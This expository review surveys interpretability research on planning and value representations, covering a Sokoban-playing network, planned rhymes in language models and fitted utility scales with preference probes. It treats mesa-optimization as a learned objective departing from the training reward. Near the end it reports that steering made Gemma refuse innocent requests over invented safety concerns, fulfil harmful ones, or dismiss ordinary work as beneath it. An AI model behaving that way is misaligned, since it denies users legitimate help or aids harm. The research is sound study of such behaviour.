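Given these results, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that which squares are active in the path channels gives the plan, and how active they are works like a value. The channels can represent several routes at once, each with a strength on the same scale, and the strongest determines the push. Changes in strength also spread along a route, so a problem at one end lowers the activation at the other. The network's other heuristics can influence the choice by adding or subtracting activation, much as a chess program combines every consideration into a single score.

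If the later account is right, it may explain why the 2024 study found no values attached to separate plans. In that account, the value is spread over the squares of the route and settles gradually as neighbouring squares raise and lower each other's values.

The 2025 study states that it "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a conference slide deck by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, is worded a little more cautiously. It lists "sort of a value function" among the things the researchers can identify, and calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". For a single box, the network forms several routes, as search requires. Whether the winner-takes-all contest picks the best one depends on what a route's strength measures.

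### A longer route with a head start

A good measure of a route under the training reward would include its length, because each step subtracts 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues concede that the strengths do not capture length at all. They attribute the agent's usual preference for short routes to how the routes grow. Each layer extends a route by one square, so a short route connects first, gains strength and suppresses competing routes.

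The researchers tested this by giving a long route a head start. In one level, a box can reach its target by a route of 13 squares or a route of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations without their last two squares. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with more activation because the weights for going straight are strong. The network kept the longer route and deleted the shorter one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short route two, the network kept the short route.

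In the first case, the network chose a route that needs six more pushes, which would lose it 0.6 points in training. Taufeeque and colleagues read this as a benign difference between the network's values and its training reward, in which the network values a plan that is close to completion over one that is short. They treat the mismatch as a small example of the danger described in the literature on mesa-optimizers, where a learned objective departs from the intended one.

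But we would expect the same result even if the strengths were not values. Water poured into a maze reaches the exit by the shortest route first, although nothing in the water measures the routes. If someone fills most of a longer channel in advance, the water may reach the exit that way instead, but this would not mean that the water's values had changed.

On very large boards, a route's activation fades as the route gets longer. This seems to be a side effect of training on small boards, since it makes the network lose the route altogether, though it looks a little like discounting a distant reward. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, where it had previously failed beyond 15 × 15. In the test with the head start, the stronger route was the longer one.

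### Ranking routes and ranking outcomes

In both experiments, the competing routes put a box on the same target, so their outcomes differ only in the penalty for steps, which the strengths don't reflect. The contest therefore ranks routes by how soon and how strongly they connect. In the levels the network trained on, this usually gives the same answer as comparing total rewards would, but it is better described as a race between routes than as a ranking of outcomes.

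Arrival order is itself an ordering, and some standard search algorithms depend on it. Breadth-first search finds the shortest path by exploring all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on, and it stops at the goal without comparing the totals of two routes. Choosing routes by arrival order is therefore a good reason to say that the DRC searches. On the ladder of claims, the network represents several options with strengths on one scale, and the strengths decide the choice, but we lack evidence that they depend on how good the result would be.

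The network may still evaluate outcomes in places that nobody has traced. The choice of target for a box can determine whether a level remains solvable, and Bush and colleagues saw the network change which target it was sending a box to. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered boxes in new directions in 2024, the edits seemed to work only when they did not lead to an obvious dead end. Something in the network apparently counteracts edits that would lead to bad results. It could be an estimate of how the level will turn out, or a learned rule such as "don't push a box against a wall unless its target is there".

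The uninterpreted channels may be involved, because the network seems to rely on them more in difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network picks, regardless of which plan is best. This is odd behaviour for a network that evaluates outcomes, though it might happen if the network evaluates them poorly.

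The claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer is therefore better supported for its search than for its objective. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The DRC represents where the targets are, but the aim of getting boxes onto them seems to lie in the weights that start routes at boxes and targets and stop them there. No known part of the network scores a finished arrangement of boxes. A looser definition requires only a learned process that generates options and selects one that achieves the goal. The network meets that definition, and so does the maze network that fills in dead ends.

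Training on Sokoban put little pressure on the network to learn more than this, because every target is worth the same. A network trained on targets of different worth, with the worth visible on the board, would have to weigh distance against worth. Researchers could then raise the worth of the unchosen target by too little to change the agent's choice. The strength of the losing route on the box's square should rise if the network evaluates outcomes, and stay the same if the routes only race.

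## Interventions on planned words in language models

Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token of existing text. This task doesn't explicitly require planning, but some texts are hard to write without it. The last word of a rhyming line has to rhyme and also make sense after the words before it. A writer who starts looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line may find that no rhyming word fits. Researchers have therefore used rhymes to test whether models select the last word of a line before they begin writing the line. A model that does so might compare several endings by how good the finished line would be, or it might select one without comparing it to others.

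### Preparing for later tokens

Next-token training can teach a model to prepare for tokens further ahead. Attention heads let later tokens use what the model computed at earlier ones, so an error at a later token can change how the model processes the earlier ones. Write θ_i for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for its prediction error at position j. Each training step is based on the sum

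Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i improve later predictions, possibly making the prediction at i worse.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features that are useful only for later tokens. *Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes because they help predict the next token, and that also happen to help later. The paper separates the two with *myopic training*, which stops the loss at later positions from influencing how the model learns to compute at earlier ones. A myopic model can still produce breadcrumbs, but it gets no training signal to pre-cache. The gap between its performance and that of a normal model therefore measures how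 much pre-caching helps.

The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. A two-layer network reads a series of random numbers x. At each position, it must output Σ sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers with probability p, and otherwise repeat the current number. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives. With p = 0.3, the normal network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed, the normal network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network.

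Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text, where they trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, in both ways. The normal version had a prediction error of 3.28, the myopic version 3.40, and a version that could not use earlier tokens 5.33. So the myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that most of the useful information consisted of breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

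Pre-caching alone is not evidence of a value ordering. When the network stores a sine for a later calculation, it has no options to choose between.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

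The researchers described the model's activations with a second network of 30 million features and traced which features led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token between the two lines, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the word only on reaching it. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhymes, which then activated the features for the two candidate words.

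When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote different words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In another test, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", intervening at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

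Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or their feature network may have missed some plans.

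This is good evidence for a plan that affects the whole line. It also suggests that the model compares endings, since it represents two at once and can fall back on the second. But the experiments measured how active each word's features were and did not test whether that activity depended on how good the finished line would be. The model may have chosen "rabbit" over "habit" simply because carrots suggest rabbits. Similarly, the Sokoban network could choose a route because it connected first.

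In the "green" example, the model wrote a sensible line ending in a word that spoiled the rhyme, which also suggests that it did not check the planned word again after the newline. An evaluator could still have chosen the original ending, since injecting a word may bypass the step that would have rejected it.

### Working backward from the planned word

Later studies set stricter conditions for calling something a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could probably predict the future output of a model that is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan. They therefore require that a representation of a word cause the model both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write words that prepare for it (*backward planning*).

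Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a test for planning in single features. The feature must promote a token that the model writes later. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token, they call this *improvisation*.

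They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion weights, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed the test. The features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

The same model did plan in some of the 60 short programming tasks the researchers analysed. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. While the model was predicting a comma, a feature promoted the "1" that it would write several tokens later. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, a feature for "sort" led the model to begin with the name of the list it was about to sort. Without the feature, it began a different program, which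 also failed.

If the model had ranked several complete programs by whether they would work, one might expect it to switch to another working program. The failures are only weak evidence against a ranking, because the model may have been unable to produce another solution, and steering can also impair it. But a model that has only ever represented one program can pass the test.

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with size in the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model must first write "an". The 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

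Features for words like "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where it had been wrong. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the planned word works partly through intermediate features that promote the article. This is backward planning over a very short distance. But each prompt was written to suggest one answer, so the task does not show how the model would choose between, say, an accountant and a bookkeeper.

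Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan and retrieved the sound of the first line's ending near the end of the second. In the larger models, steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the intended rhyme in about 40% of cases. Steering also changed the words in between, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after its original words as after the steered ones.

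Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion weights, some from the same Qwen family. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other, and added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. Without this change, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

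To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the last word again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with, so the rest of the second line must have made such a word more likely. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in answers to questions in all 23 models.

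The two studies may disagree partly because their tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, but their test could pick up a shared topic. If many lines that rhyme with "night" are about darkness and light, a second line on the same topic will often end in "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme.

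Both studies found more planning in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training does little to encourage models to plan backward. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from the wrong article, so this training may encourage planning more. Current models are much larger than most of those studied and receive more reinforcement learning, so they may plan further ahead.

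### Where models store the rhyme and where they use it

The effect of steering at the last word of the first line has a simpler explanation than planning. Steering there may change which word the next line should rhyme with, much as editing the prompt would. Evidence that information about the rhyme has moved to the newline is more informative, because the newline has no sound of its own.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) therefore tested separately whether a probe can decode a planned rhyme and whether the model uses it. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and the signal tended to grow with model size in all three families they tested. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced a token's activations in every layer.

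| Model | Last word of the first line replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In the other models, a probe found the rhyme there, but replacing it made almost no difference because these models kept attending to the first line's last word. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves to the newline at around layer 30, and five attention heads carry most of it. Patching only the path through these heads switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing all the newline's activations in the best single layer.

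These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, though Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows only that the model moves a rhyme from one token to another, and a rhyme rules out most endings without ranking the rest.

Smaller models do not seem to use the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the suppress-and-inject experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a word worked best just before the model had to write the rhyme. Even there, the injected word became probable enough to change the text in only two of seven combinations of model and feature network.

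Injecting a word at the newline usually made the model say it immediately. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word came first in 703 and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. The injected features were chosen for the words they promote, so they might miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore also replaced all the newline's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation.

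### Plans for a paragraph

A model could represent a paragraph's topic before starting to write it. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break and inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt. They then scored how similar the copy's text was to the original next paragraph. The copy scored 0.43, compared with an average of 0.20 for unrelated text and 0.82 for new paragraphs written with the full context. A second method, which translated the activations into a summary of the paragraph's meaning and then into text, scored 0.55. A model shown the first five tokens of the original paragraph scored 0.50.

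The break therefore contains about as much information as the first five tokens. The researchers could often recover the general subject from it, but the details much less often. When they decoded outlines of whole documents from activations at the start of each document, only 24% shared even basic details with the real outline.

An experiment on Gemma-2-9B tested when the next topic becomes available. In text that switched topics, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture, the similarity to the second topic was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to focus on the current paragraph until it ends.

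Pochinkov and colleagues count any decodable information about future text as planning, which is a much weaker standard than requiring forward and backward planning. In some of their experiments, the prompt specified the second paragraph's topic, so the model could have retrieved it from the prompt at the paragraph break. The method also recovers only one continuation, so it can't show whether the model also represented alternatives.

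### Alternatives that the model does not write

To compare endings, a model has to keep more than one in view. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested for this in tasks such as finding a path, where several answers can be correct. They compressed blocks of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. For codes A and B, this *mutual information* is

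I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log( p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b)) ).

Mutual information is zero if the codes are independent and rises as one better predicts the other. Before the model answered, its activations shared more information with correct paths it did not go on to write than with decoys. The strength of this effect depended on task difficulty and model quality.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that models represent alternatives. However, its evidence is correlational, and the information could be a by-product of reading the problem, since every correct path has to follow the connections in the prompt. Detecting an alternative also doesn't show what value the model assigns to it, because a model could represent two correct paths without scoring either.

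Some evidence points towards commitment instead. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses the term *prolepsis* for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in an early layer and no later layer reverses it, even if the answer is wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, rhyming words appear at layer 14 and persist to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appear in layers 11 to 14 and are gone by layer 15, somewhat like the winning moves that disappear inside Leela. Jacopin suggests that both models search for a rhyme but only Gemma commits to one.

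"Search" has a looser meaning here than in the Sokoban studies. Finding rhyming words in the middle layers doesn't show that the model predicts the line each would produce and selects the best. The difference between the two models is a hypothesis based on a single comparison. A corrected version of the paper withdrew an earlier claim that the planning site was the same as in Claude, because the intervention worked at the last token before the rhyme.

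### When a planned word would count as a ranked outcome

In a poem, the outcome is the finished text, so a value ordering would have to rank the couplet that ends in "rabbit" against the one that ends in "habit". The activity of the "rabbit" feature is not enough to show such a ranking, because it may only reflect how likely the text is to end that way. Language models learn to predict text, so one would expect them to forecast the ending. An experiment therefore has to separate how likely an ending is from how good it would be.

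An experiment could vary what the reader wants by stating in the prompt either that the reader loves poems about animals or that the reader hates them. Both prompts mention animals, so both might make "rabbit" more active by association, but a score for the finished couplet should rise with the first prompt and fall with the second. The experiment should also use unfamiliar criteria, such as arbitrary points assigned to different endings in the prompt, so that the model can't rely on a learned response.

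A further test would be to forbid comparisons in the prompt. Claude led up to "rabbit" with a comparison using "like", so this would make a good line ending in "rabbit" harder to write, although the word would rhyme as well as before. A model that evaluates finished lines should lower the score of "rabbit" at the newline, before it writes any of the next line. If the model only commits to a suitable rhyme, the difficulty might not affect its output until halfway through the line.

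As in the corridor with two exits, evidence of a value ordering would have to include a score for the rejected word as well as the chosen one. Researchers would have to edit these scores without changing the features that represent the words, and check that the whole line changes to fit the word that now scores highest.

None of the rhyme experiments changed a word's score while keeping the word the same. They changed which word was active, which is like telling the model what to write. Researchers can vary an option's value more easily when a model chooses between whole tasks, because they can offer the same task at different prices.

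## Preferences among tasks and outcomes in language models

Researchers can infer a language model's preferences from its choices between tasks or possible events, much as economists infer people's preferences from their purchases. A model *prefers* one option to another if it picks that option more often. From thousands of these choices, researchers can fit a numerical value to each option and then search the model's activations for a representation of these values. This work has produced the best evidence so far for a value signal inside a language model. In one model, adding a single direction to the activations at the words of a task makes the model pick that task almost every time. But the signal ranks tasks differently depending on the character the model is playing, and scoring tasks may not be the same as scoring their outcomes.

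### From choices to a scale

The usual method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It supposes that the utility of each option x varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x), and that the chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

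where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak in 69% of trials and an apartment over a horse in 84%. For simplicity, let the denominator be 1 for every pair. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84, the horse's utility is 0.5 higher than the kayak's, and the apartment's is 1 higher than the horse's. If the kayak has utility 0, the horse has 0.5 and the apartment 1.5.

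Some scale would have fitted those two comparisons whatever the percentages were. The third pair tests the scale, which predicts that the model will pick the apartment over the kayak in Φ(1.5) = 93% of trials. If the model mostly picked the kayak, its choices would form a cycle and no three numbers could reproduce them. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are consistent with each other, but, as with the representation theorems, it does not show that the model contains the numbers.

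### Five hundred possible events

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted scales of this kind to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They presented each model with two descriptions at a time as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For each pair they collected 20 answers, ten in each order.

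Mazeika and colleagues fitted each scale using only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, then tested it on other pairs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the scale predicted the preferred option 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a scale fitted to coin flips. Accuracy rose with the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), and circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models.

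They also tested whether the models treat gambles as expected utility theory requires. The utility of a lottery L should be the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o).

If a model assigns utility 1 to $100 and 0 to $0, it should assign 0.5 to a 50% chance of $100. The gap between the utility models assigned to gambles and the gambles' expected utility shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87. Another test gave no probabilities in the prompt. There, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should roughly equal the average utility of the individual candidates winning. The gap also shrank with capability in this test, though less regularly.

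Another test used 20 short stories in which one state leads to another. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out. If a model values the hard work for what it leads to, its utility for the first state should be an average of its utilities for the endings, weighted by their probabilities. More capable models fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

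These tests measure more than a list of likes and dislikes, because they relate the score of an uncertain or intermediate state to the scores of its results. But a model could pass them without deriving one score from the others. People often write that half a chance of a prize is worth about half the prize, and that effort is good because success is good. A model that learned each of those attitudes separately would produce similar scores.

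The scale also predicts some choices outside the two-option format. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In Llama models, a linear probe predicted the utility of an event from the activations produced by its description. The probe was near chance in the model with 1 billion weights and nearly as accurate as the fitted scale in the model with 70 billion. But a probe could do quite well just by separating bad events, such as asteroid impacts, from good ones, such as getting money.

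To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A modest preference can produce a ratio that large. Suppose that a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. The implied exchange rate is then exp(0.46/0.2), or about 10 to 1. But if the denominator in the choice formula is 1, the model would pick Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives in only 68% of trials. The ratio is large because utility in this example rises slowly with the number of lives saved.

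### Indifference and wording

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no direct way to indicate indifference. When two options are close in value, models often choose the same letter even after the options are swapped. GPT-4o leans towards "A" in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answers "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, whichever is listed first, but if the sum is raised to $10,000 or lowered to $1,000, its choice depends on the option instead of its position. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and preference scales fitted to the averaged choices predict new choices better.

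This reply is good but incomplete. A fixed bias towards one letter would also show up mainly in close pairs, but under either explanation, options that are far apart really do differ.

The reply helps less with conclusions that depend on slight tendencies to choose one option over another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave a model the option of saying it was indifferent, and the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. A model can tend to favour one country's citizens over another's whenever it has to choose, but still say their lives count equally when that answer is allowed. In that case, the tendency shows up in forced choices, and it is unclear whether it would affect any other decision.

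Studies disagree about how much a model's measured preferences depend on the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities they measured for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion questions and found much less stability. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). The question format may explain part of the disagreement, since a model rating a single statement has nothing to compare it with. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) raises the broader worry that the setting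 in which a company deploys a model changes the preferences researchers measure.

### More of a good thing

A fitted scale summarizes choices among a fixed set of options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked in *Incoherent Values?* whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new options. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of events from *Utility Engineering*, changing only the feature that made each event good or bad. Each event and its six versions formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after people reviewed them and GPT-5.5 checked them. The model being tested then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and statement, a curve of seven percentages shows how often the model picked the ladder's event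 at each step. The curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini was more coherent than the full model both times, so coherence did not increase with size. Letting the models reason before answering improved coherence more than making them larger.

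The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A curve that falls from 50% to 48% at one step and rises at every other step fails. If falls at the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 41.3% would mean that about one step in seven went the wrong way. Such a model could still order most pairs of unrelated events correctly, because a kayak and an asteroid impact are much further apart in value than two neighbouring steps of a ladder. However, a curve that stays at 0% or 100% throughout passes without showing any sensitivity to the improvement. The results are consistent with a coarse ranking that orders outcomes well when their values differ greatly but is unreliable when they are close.

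There may also be more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, populations and radioactive half-lives, presenting each pair in both orders and with four wordings. A mixture of several rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking.

A mixture of rankings can look incoherent even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random: apartment, horse, kayak; horse, kayak, apartment; or kayak, apartment, horse. It picks the apartment over the horse, the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over the apartment, each two times out of three, so its overall preferences form a cycle. If models work like this, researchers have to find out which ranking is active before they look for its scores in the activations.

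### A direction that predicts which task a model picks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B for an *evaluative representation*, which represents how good something is for the model in its present context. In their example, a model could represent an ice cream as good (an evaluation) or as cold (a description).

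The researchers replaced events with tasks. The model read two requests, chose one and carried it out, so its choice had at least a small consequence. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics, simple instructions, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. The researchers used the model's choices to fit a utility to each task. They then gave the model each task on its own, recorded its activations near the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the utility. They call the direction defined by the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

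On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When a whole topic, such as coding, was left out and the probe was tested on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could achieve this by recognizing the kind of task. Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and avoid harmful requests, so the topic alone helps a great deal in predicting its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a request is about but makes no choices. This probe did worse than the original in both models, and the gap was larger on unfamiliar topics.

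*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project, also tested Gemma before its training as an assistant. A probe on that version predicted the assistant's preferences with a correlation of 0.63. Some of the signal therefore comes from learning to predict text, perhaps because predicting what people write requires representing what they would like.

### When the preferences change

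An evaluation should change when the model's preferences do, even if the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt and measured how much more often the model picked tasks about cheese. The change in the probe's reading correlated with the change in behaviour at about 0.95.

The probe might just be responding to the word "cheese" appearing twice, so they also used tasks that paired something the model had been told to hate with a type of task it likes, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. The readings still followed the choices, at 0.86. In a finer test, they wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed only one sentence, from a dislike of a subject to an interest in it. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject showed the largest rise in the probe's reading in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

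In one test, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and supplied an answer fulfilling each request as if the model had written it. They read the probe at the end of the answer. The table gives the average reading for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

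| Probe | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The sign reverses for Gemma's activations under the villain character, so the direction that marks tasks the assistant likes now marks tasks the villain likes. The sign does not reverse for the text encoder, which received the same conversations, including the description of the villain.

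But the clean reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both places, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. In a similar test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie also reversed the text encoder's sign, so the encoder is not purely descriptive either. The cheese and biography results are firmer evidence because they held in both models.

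### Pushing the choice and removing the direction

To see whether Gemma uses the signal, the researchers showed it two tasks, added the preference vector to the activations on one task's words, and subtracted it from those on the other's. At the strongest setting, Gemma picked a task about 99% of the time when the vector was added and about 1% of the time when it was subtracted. The vector used was only 6% as long as the activations, and it changed Gemma's choices even when one task was harmful and the other was not. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

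Changing the reading for only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's reading could make Gemma reject it every time, but raising it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already rated most ordinary tasks highly.

The earlier report found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model was already undecided. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since the earlier probe came from layer 31, while the later study found that pushes work mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best in layer 23. The researchers chose the final range of push strengths after seeing the results, so its exact endpoints are exploratory.

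Steering barely worked in Qwen. It moved the probability of choosing a task by 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better. Steering up to 40 times as strong didn't help. The test covered only ten pairs, and Qwen uses different subsets of its weights for different tokens, which may make it harder to steer with one fixed direction. But so far the causal evidence comes from a single model.

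Even in Gemma, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same after Gilg and colleagues erased the preference vector from the model's activations. Erasing a random direction changed more of them. This is surprising because if Gemma chose tasks by comparing readings along the preference vector alone, erasing it should have left nothing to compare. Other directions probably carry the same information. Further probes, each trained after erasing the directions found by earlier ones, still predicted preferences on familiar kinds of task, though not across topics. Gemma can therefore choose without the preference vector, even though a push along it is enough to decide the choice.

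In an activation patching experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the token that closes the user's message with those from the same prompt with the task order reversed. This flipped Gemma's choice in 56.9% of cases. Patching a single layer worked in layers 28 to 34 and had almost no effect before layer 25 or from layer 35 on. Interventions on the words of the tasks therefore work in earlier layers than those that seem to hold the finished choice, as one would expect if the model first scores the tasks and then stores the winner.

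Part of what it stores is only a position. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, patching still flipped the choice in about 31% of cases, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same.

### Preference or compliance

A direction that makes a villain persona like cruelty and a cheese-lover persona like cheese might track how well a task complies with the prompt, rather than how much the persona likes the task.

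Several results count against the idea that the direction represents obedience to the character's description. Gilg and colleagues could push the evil character into choosing helpful tasks, which its prompt told it to despise. If the direction represented obedience, a push on either task should have favoured the harmful one, but the push favoured whichever task they applied it to. They also trained the probe without any character in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of 11 versions that other researchers had trained to have different characters, and those versions had no character description in their prompts to obey.

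On open-ended prompts, steering Gemma down made it refuse innocent requests because of invented safety concerns. Steering it up raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 0% to 65%, but it also sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it, which simple obedience would not explain.

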